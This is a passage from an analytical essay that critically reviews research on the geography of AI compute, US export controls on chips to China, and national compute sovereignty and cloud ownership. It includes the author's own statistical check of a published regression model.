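The paper contains a few small errors. According to the text, only the United States had more A100 regions than V100 regions, but the table lists one A100 region and no V100 regions for each of Israel, Italy and Sweden. The text also counts five GPU regions in Latin America where the table has six, and the table's totals for the European Union don't match the sums for its member countries. None of these errors moves a country from one group to another, but the eight H100 regions are better evidence of the American lead than the ratio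 of A100 to V100 regions.

### Would a rule on local training bind anyone?

Suppose the Netherlands required an independent audit of every model before a Dutch data centre could train it. A developer who disliked the rule could rent the same chips in the United States. Lehdonvirta and colleagues themselves provide the best evidence for this objection to national rules, because their explanation of the American lead assumes that developers can easily move training between countries. If they can, the Dutch rule would mostly change where developers train and have little effect on the models they sell.

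The rule would bind some developers, such as a hospital or ministry whose data cannot leave the country, or a company that trains a model for it. Several countries could adopt the same rule, but it would cover most computing capacity only if the United States were one of them. The Dutch government could instead ban the sale of unaudited models. Its power would then come from its market, as the European Union's does, and it would not need a data centre.

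Brazil's position may be stronger than its place in the South implies, because a company that needs fast responses for Brazilian users has a reason to stay in Brazil even if it dislikes the rules. But many uses of AI, such as drafting a document, still work with a short delay, and a company can run those from abroad.

Compute governance appealed to Lehdonvirta and colleagues partly because it might help states that lack both AI companies and a large market. But developers can most easily do without data centres in those same states. The United States could use compute governance much more effectively, but it already has jurisdiction over most leading developers.

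### Where AI compute is now

The 2023 map is now dated, and Lehdonvirta's lab has updated only part of it. In March 2026, Lehdonvirta, Kässi and colleagues (2026) released counts of availability zones by company, country and year from 2006 to 2025 in the *Digital Economic Security Lab (DIESL) Data Repository*. They added the European providers OVHcloud, Hetzner and Exoscale to the original six. The data description mentions no chip types, so the release can show where the cloud has spread but not which countries have moved from South to North.

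The OECD's current dataset is better suited to that. Its software queries the providers' systems for the chips available in each zone, and the dataset now includes Google's TPUs. It sorts chips into four tiers and gives each zone the tier of its best chip. It still omits Huawei, which matters for any count of China, and it doesn't record how many chips each zone has.

A later census, described on the website Daily Planet without its authors' names, counted 225 cloud regions and found AI chips in 132 of them, across 33 countries. Since 2023, the number of regions with AI chips had grown by almost a third, but the number of countries with them had risen by only three. This comparison is rough because the two counts may not cover the same companies or chips.

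The best source for quantities is Epoch AI, a research group that estimates national shares from customs records, which it can do because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, says the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China had about 18% of the chips by number, but many were less powerful models.

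Other estimates give the same ranking. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the United States had about 75% of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers in March 2025, and China had about 15%. The Chinese figures are the least certain, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats them as lower bounds. Other countries share the small remainder. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* describes Germany, Japan and France as having only "marginal roles", although all three were in the Compute North.

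These figures fit economies of scale better than slow diffusion. If American data centres had merely received the new chips first, their share should have started to fall as other countries caught up, but it rose while global capacity more than tripled each year. Slow diffusion may still be happening with older chips, since Lehdonvirta's census and Epoch's estimates measure different things.

### Have the US export controls worked?

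Lehdonvirta and colleagues judged that the controls "appear to have worked", because no hyperscaler offered an H100, H800 or A800 in China. This was reasonable evidence for the H100, since the United States had barred its export to China from the start. The first controls date from 7 October 2022, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The wider rules that also covered the A800 and H800 took effect on 17 November 2023, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. The evidence for these two chips was therefore weak, because a ban that began after the October census can hardly explain why no cloud offered them.

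A census of public clouds would also miss smuggled chips. One interviewee said these chips would probably end up in private clusters, and that a hyperscaler would not advertise them for fear of losing its legal business with Nvidia.

American policy has since changed several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips across much of the world. It exempted 18 allies and partners, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule. In January 2026 it also loosened the rules for China, so that officials would consider sales of the H200, a more capable successor to the H100, case by case instead of normally refusing them. The conditions included a 25% charge, independent testing and a cap on sales at half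 the volume shipped within the United States, according to the website *Geopolitics & The Chip Wars* (2026). Exporters also had to show that the sales would not reduce supply to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that selling China three million H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Chips had not reached the mainland in those numbers by November. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites Reuters reporting that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong and that Beijing had let in only some. Several large Chinese internet companies had received roughly 10,000 each. China's shortage of H200s was therefore partly Beijing's choice.

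The US tightened its controls again on 19 November 2026. According to *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil now need an American licence unless a US company operates the data centre. Foreign data centres that supply "significant volumes of computing power" to companies headquartered in China have 90 days to get a licence or risk losing future supplies. The new rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. Chinese companies had been training models in rented data centres in Thailand and Malaysia, both in the Compute South in 2023. Washington, rather than either host country, imposed the new limits on that trade.

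Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved chips equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the computing power in China. Part of the evidence is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites a separate estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips over the same two years and discusses whether regulators could verify where chips are.

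*US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Chinese experts who expect American pressure to speed up the move to Chinese chips. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory.

The 2024 judgement therefore stands only in a weaker form. The controls have made advanced chips scarcer and more expensive in China, and have probably held down its share of global compute. But they haven't kept the chips out, and until November 2026 they did little to stop Chinese companies from renting them abroad. It is hard to say how much of China's small share is due to the controls, because American companies were also buying chips at an enormous rate.

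### How the "compute divide" entered policy

Lehdonvirta and colleagues borrowed the phrase "compute divide" from research on the gap between universities and companies, and applied it to the gap between countries. The OECD then made their census the basis of an official indicator. Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues, in *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, set out the method in a 2025 working paper with two more co-authors. OECD's *The geography of AI compute* reports that 13 member countries had chips suited to training in 2023 and four had only chips suited to deployment. (It also mentions 101 cloud regions in member countries. That figure includes regions without GPUs and matches the 101 GPU regions worldwide only by coincidence.)

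The OECD plans to use the data in an index of national AI capacity, but it advises against treating a high count as success in itself, because a country may reasonably rent compute abroad or share it with its neighbours. *From Cloud to Country*, from the trade publication OODA Loop, describes a stark divide in which the United States and China host nearly half of all AI-ready cloud regions. That is correct for regions, but it understates the two countries' combined share of computing power and hides the gap between them. Epoch estimates that they have over four fifths of the computing power, and that the United States has about seven times as much as China.

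The United Nations has been concerned with poorer countries' access to compute. Its AI Advisory Body called for "federated access", and an early draft of the Global Digital Compact promised cooperation on compute among developing countries, according to another Lawfare article. In Washington, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment treat AI infrastructure in *The Compute Coalition* as a contest over the global balance of power, in which democracies have a short time to pull ahead.

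*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) covers 47 countries and territories, and records what happens within each one separately from what companies headquartered there do. Vietnam hosts four positions in the AI supply chain but its companies hold only one, while Switzerland hosts one and its companies hold nine. Liu and Turobov conclude that neither hosting a position nor being home to the company that holds it is enough to give a government control.

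## Who owns the computing power, and can a country gain control of it?

A government can inspect a data centre on its territory, but another government may also be able to give the owner orders. Under the US Cloud Act of 2018, American authorities can require an American company to hand over data it holds, wherever the servers are. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act gives US intelligence agencies a similar reach, and China's National Intelligence Law probably has comparable effects on Chinese companies. In June 2025 Microsoft France confirmed under oath at a French Senate hearing that it could not guarantee to keep data stored in France from US authorities, according to the newsletter article *Sovereign Compute*.

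The owner's home government could also order the company to stop serving a country. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2025), in *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world*, illustrate the possible damage with a brief accidental outage at one Amazon data centre in Virginia. Banking apps, warehouses and Roomba vacuum cleaners stopped working. A complete and lasting loss of cloud services would be far worse, but is very unlikely.

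Location can still be the bigger risk. Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies* recounts how drones hit Amazon data centres in West Asia in March 2026, after which airports came to a halt and a stock market closed. Ukraine had faced this danger after Russia's 2022 attack and moved its critical government registries to American cloud platforms, giving up some legal control over the data to make them safer.

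### Three levels of compute sovereignty

Compute sovereignty is a country's control over the computing power it relies on. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, divide it into three questions: how much AI compute is on the country's territory, which countries' companies own the data centres, and which countries' companies supply the chips. They answered these questions for the six cloud providers in the October 2023 census and three European ones, OVHcloud, Hetzner and Exoscale. In this later count, they found AI chips in 132 cloud regions across 33 countries.

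Europe does well when the regions are counted by territory. The European Union had 27 of the 132, the United States 26 and China 22, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Twenty-four countries had chips suited to training, and the other nine had only chips suited to inference. Brazil was the only country in South America with either kind, and South Africa was the only one in Africa.

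American companies operated 87 of the regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies only six, Satariano and Mozur reported in a 2025 New York Times article carried by the NZ Herald. Sixty-three of the American companies' regions were abroad. Even Chinese providers depended on an American supplier for chips. Sixteen of their 19 regions outside China used Nvidia chips, which the providers had bought before US restrictions stopped such purchases.

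In terms of ownership, Hawkins and her co-authors consider a country most sovereign when domestic companies run the data centres within its borders. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualified. This result depends partly on which providers the census covered. It included no Indian, Japanese or South Korean companies, so none of those countries could have qualified. The researchers acknowledge that smaller local providers may add meaningful capacity.

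The three levels also call for different policies. A government that attracts foreign data centres makes its supply of computing more secure, but it has to find energy, water and land for them, and their owners still answer to another state.

Lehdonvirta told the New York Times that countries that produce compute might gain the kind of influence that oil producers have had. The comparison fits rented computing well, and may even understate the danger, because a country can store oil for months but can't stockpile cloud access. It fits chips less well, because a country can keep using chips it already has for years after the supplier stops deliveries.

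### How much do American companies run abroad?

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) criticises the 2023 map for considering only the law of the place where a data centre stands. A state can also claim authority over its own companies' conduct abroad. Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins had already named ownership as the next question, and they submitted their own study of it to a journal in December 2023.

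Richardson and colleagues used the AI search tool Perplexity to find data centre projects in 193 countries, then checked the entries by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion. American companies operated 18% of these projects by number and 48% by investment value, a proxy for computing capacity. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American shares were 27% by number and 56% by value. Chinese companies operated 8% of all projects by number and 5% by value, though these figures are probably too low because China publishes little about its computing.

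The researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects, which made up 36% of the total value. American companies' share of the sample's value is therefore at least 48%, and would be 84% if they ran all of these projects. The sample itself is uncertain, since it relies on public announcements and includes data centres that have not been built yet.

Washington could use these companies to regulate chips that are already abroad, which export controls on new shipments cannot cover. The companies could record who uses the chips and check whether AI developers keep their promises. Richardson and colleagues caution that a legal claim does not guarantee control, because several governments may claim authority over the same building, and the outcome depends on enforcement and the company's cooperation.

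### Why does a country get American or Chinese cloud?

Lehdonvirta's 2025 study builds on weaponised interdependence, a theory by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs because large hubs are cheaper and more useful than small ones. A state with legal power over a hub can use it to spy on others or cut them off. The first Trump administration used the payment messaging network SWIFT to reimpose a financial blockade on Iran. Farrell and Newman wrote mainly about networks with American and European hubs, but a country that wants cloud computing can now choose between American and Chinese hubs.

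Lehdonvirta and colleagues counted 526 availability zones in October 2023. Of these, 73 were in the United States, 137 in mainland China and 316 in 37 other countries and territories. American companies owned 219 of the 316 and Chinese companies owned 97. They measured each place's "hub attachment" as the share of its zones that American companies owned. It was 100% in Finland, Switzerland and Taiwan, and zero in Malaysia and Thailand.

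They considered three explanations for these differences:

- Economic forces: cloud companies build where their customers are, including exporters from their own country, so the cloud should follow trade.
- Great-power rivalry: Washington and Beijing push countries to accept their own companies and reject the rival's.
- Third-country choice: governments steer towards the power they trust, using procurement rules, subsidies and controls on foreign investment.

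Rivalry and third-country choice would both give allies of the United States more American cloud, so the study looks at conflict to tell them apart. Under rivalry, a country in conflict with China could have more Chinese cloud, because a great power might combine military pressure with digital expansion. China did this when it sponsored an Alibaba data centre in Manila while its ships clashed with Filipino vessels. If governments choose for themselves, a country in conflict with China should have less Chinese cloud.

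The researchers measured imports and exports as the balance of each country's trade with the United States against its trade with China. For cooperation, they gave a country +1 if it was in NATO or was a designated major US ally, and −1 if it was a member or observer of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security bloc that includes China (Hong Kong also got −1). For conflict, they gave +1 to a country that had opposed the United States in a militarised dispute since 1990 and −1 to one that had opposed China. Everyone else got zero. They then rescaled all four variables so that zero is the average and one unit is one standard deviation. Their preferred model is:

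log-odds of US ownership = 0.86 + 0.38 × imports + 0.15 × exports + 0.30 × cooperation − 0.40 × conflict

The odds are the chance that a zone is American-owned divided by the chance that it is Chinese-owned. For an average country, all four variables are zero, so the log-odds are 0.86. This means the odds are about 2.4 to 1 and the chance of American ownership is about 70%. If conflict with the United States relative to China rises by one unit, the log-odds fall to 0.46 and the chance falls to 61%.

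Going from no dispute to having one is a change of about two units. With trade and cooperation at their averages, the same formula gives about 69% for a country with no dispute, 49% for one that has had a dispute with the United States and 83% for one that has had a dispute with China.

Countries in conflict with a great power tended to host less of that power's cloud infrastructure, so Lehdonvirta and colleagues think third countries' choices explain more than great-power pressure does. Their best example is Taiwan, which imports much more from China than from the United States but hosts only American cloud infrastructure. They think such choices matter most where ownership is concentrated but the data centres are spread around the world. A cloud company doesn't depend on any single site, so its home government finds it harder to tell it where to build, while each host government can still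 block local construction. Where the physical sites are also concentrated, as in advanced chipmaking, they expect great-power rivalry to matter more.

### How strong is the evidence for countries' own choices?

The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The model treats the 316 zones as independent, but a company that enters a country often opens several zones there, so many zones result from the same decision. The model's residual deviance, which measures how far the data lie from its predictions, is 110 on 32 degrees of freedom. The two numbers would be about equal if the zones were independent.

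A common remedy is to multiply the standard errors by the square root of the ratio, here about 1.85. The last two columns below show the result. This calculation is not in the paper and is only a rough check.

| Variable | Coefficient | Published standard error | Widened standard error | Coefficient ÷ widened error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imports | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 1.3 |
| Exports | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
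| Cooperation | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 1.3 |
| Conflict | −0.40 | 0.14 | 0.26 | −1.5 |

None of these associations is significant at the usual 5% level, which requires the last figure to be about 2 or more in either direction. The researchers also fitted a fuller model that gives each country its own baseline. In that model, the effects of imports, cooperation and conflict are about as large or larger, but none is statistically significant. The researchers preferred the simpler model because the data violate an assumption of the fuller one. But the fuller model does better on the Akaike criterion, the measure of fit against complexity that they used to compare the other models.

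Even if the association with conflict were reliable, it could have several explanations. A cloud company may stay away from a hostile country because it fears losing its investment, without any government telling it to. American pressure on allies would be counted as cooperation, and the study provides no way to separate it from the allies' own wishes. In 2020 the State Department called Alibaba's and Tencent's clouds unsafe and said that more than thirty countries and territories had joined its "Clean Network" initiative.

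The data are also a single snapshot. Lehdonvirta and colleagues doubted that the year mattered much, because data centres take years to build. Yet by 2025 Satariano and Mozur listed Amazon and Google among the companies building in Singapore and Malaysia, whereas the census had found only Chinese companies in Malaysia.

Individual policies are better evidence of choice. Australia changed its law in 2020 to let it block foreign investment in critical infrastructure. German, Australian and Taiwanese agencies banned their staff from using Zoom after learning that it sent some data through servers in mainland China. These cases show that governments can act on such worries, but not how much those actions have shaped the global distribution of cloud computing.

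### Why are small rich countries the most dependent?

In *Technology dependence from scale economies*, a working paper published in November 2026, Lehdonvirta, Kilpi and Kässi put more weight on economics. They examined 23,876 public-sector digital services in 158 countries and estimated the share that ran on American cloud. It was 81% in Bahrain, 76% in Singapore, 51% in the United Kingdom, 49% in Japan, 26% in Italy, 3% in Argentina, 1% in South Korea, and zero in China and many lower-income countries.

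They conclude that weaponised interdependence does not explain this variation and propose a "scale-or-labour" model instead. In this model, a country can avoid the dominant foreign supplier by developing a domestic one, which requires a large market to cover the high cost of research and development. It can also use simpler technology that needs more staff, which is affordable where wages are low. Small rich countries can do neither because their markets are too small and their wages too high.

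This doesn't directly contradict the 2025 study, which examined whose data centres a country hosts, not how much its government uses them. But it leaves less room for strategy in a country like Singapore. Large rich countries still have a choice, and the model cannot predict whether one will end up like South Korea or the United Kingdom.

### What have governments tried?

France began its first "sovereign cloud" project in 2009 and shut it down as a failure in 2020. Lehdonvirta and colleagues attribute such failures mainly to scale, since a national provider cannot match the hyperscalers' efficiency, security or research spending. Gaia-X, a newer project shared by several European countries, has more potential customers, but its members' economic and security interests differ, which tends to hold back such joint efforts.

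Staying out of the cloud is another option. Lehdonvirta told Aalto University that much of Germany's public sector keeps its computing on its own premises, while large parts of the British government run on Amazon's cloud. Local servers avoid foreign ownership, but they use energy less efficiently than hyperscale data centres.

State-funded supercomputers solve part of the problem. LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, belongs to European public bodies but uses GPUs from the American company AMD, so it meets only the first two levels of compute sovereignty. The United States has many domestic cloud companies, but its university researchers often can't afford enough computing power. The National AI Research Resource, a pilot that began in 2024, gives them access to machines from federal agencies and private companies.

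Saari and Wu point out that European public computing mainly serves training, while most demand will come from inference. Scientists usually apply for a share of a supercomputer's time and wait their turn, but a hospital that uses an AI system all day needs a service that responds immediately. If no European company offers one on competitive terms, the hospital will probably rent from a hyperscaler, even if the model was trained on LUMI.

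The European Union's planned Cloud and AI Development Act could change who is allowed to sell such services. In March 2026, 25 chief executives of European cloud companies asked for rules on ownership and "effective control" like those of the European Defence Fund, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *European AI Sovereignty Meets the Silicon Shortage* (2026). The wider sovereignty package had just been delayed again. By July, Brussels had proposed a package that would curb the use of American cloud services for sensitive government data, The Next Web (2026) reported. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to such proposals before they become law.

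Britain has been more cautious. After a three-year investigation, its competition authority found that Amazon and Microsoft had "significant unilateral market power" but accepted voluntary commitments on switching costs and compatibility.

### Can a country buy sovereignty from a foreign company?

Every American hyperscaler has offered Europe a "sovereign cloud" since 2020, according to Lawfare. The companies promise to keep data in Europe in most cases and to process them under European rules. Lehdonvirta calls this "sovereignty-as-a-service". In the Aalto interview, he doubted that a country is really sovereign if it has to pay a company for the privilege. He wondered what would happen if the company stopped providing the service, and whether intelligence agencies could then read the data.

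In *Sovereignty-as-a-service*, Grohmann and Costa Barbosa (2026) use the same phrase to describe how Microsoft, Amazon and Google redefine sovereignty in their publicity as a technical and legal feature that customers can add. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) helps explain why that definition is narrow. One established meaning of sovereignty is a state's ability to regulate what crosses its borders. A promise to keep data in Europe supports that ability, but it doesn't stop a foreign government from giving the company orders.

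Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* found that sovereignty packages from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI can increase domestic control over infrastructure and data, but warned that buyers "will remain structurally dependent" on the sellers, as quoted by CIO Dive. Encryption can also protect data from a foreign court if the customer alone holds the keys, but it can't keep the service running after the company withdraws it. Lehdonvirta's doubts about these products therefore apply most strongly to a cut-off of service.

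### The case for managed interdependence

Full independence is probably out of reach for nearly every country, since even American companies rely on chips from Taiwan. Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence" instead. A government would list its dependencies at each layer, from minerals and energy to models and skilled staff, and deal with those it can realistically change. It would also spread its purchases among several suppliers and use procurement rules to make switching easier. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that a country behind the technological frontier may gain more from adopting AI quickly than from owning it. The World Bank advises governments to weigh the costs of domestic data centres, because computing is easy to trade across borders.

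This is sensible advice for most commercial uses, where the worst result of a dispute is a higher price or an awkward move to another provider. It is less reassuring for tax records or hospital systems, because a ministry that splits its work between Amazon and Microsoft still depends on two companies that the US government can give orders to.

The Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* proposes a compromise in which countries pool just enough computing capacity to have a fallback if a foreign supplier cuts them off. Lehdonvirta, Kilpi and Kässi also suggest that small rich countries pool their demand, since together they might support a supplier that none of them could support alone. The countries would have to agree on where to put the data centres, which companies get the contracts and who gets priority in an emergency. Judging by Gaia-X, this will probably be difficult, but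 pooling could provide the necessary scale, which the French project had no obvious way to reach.
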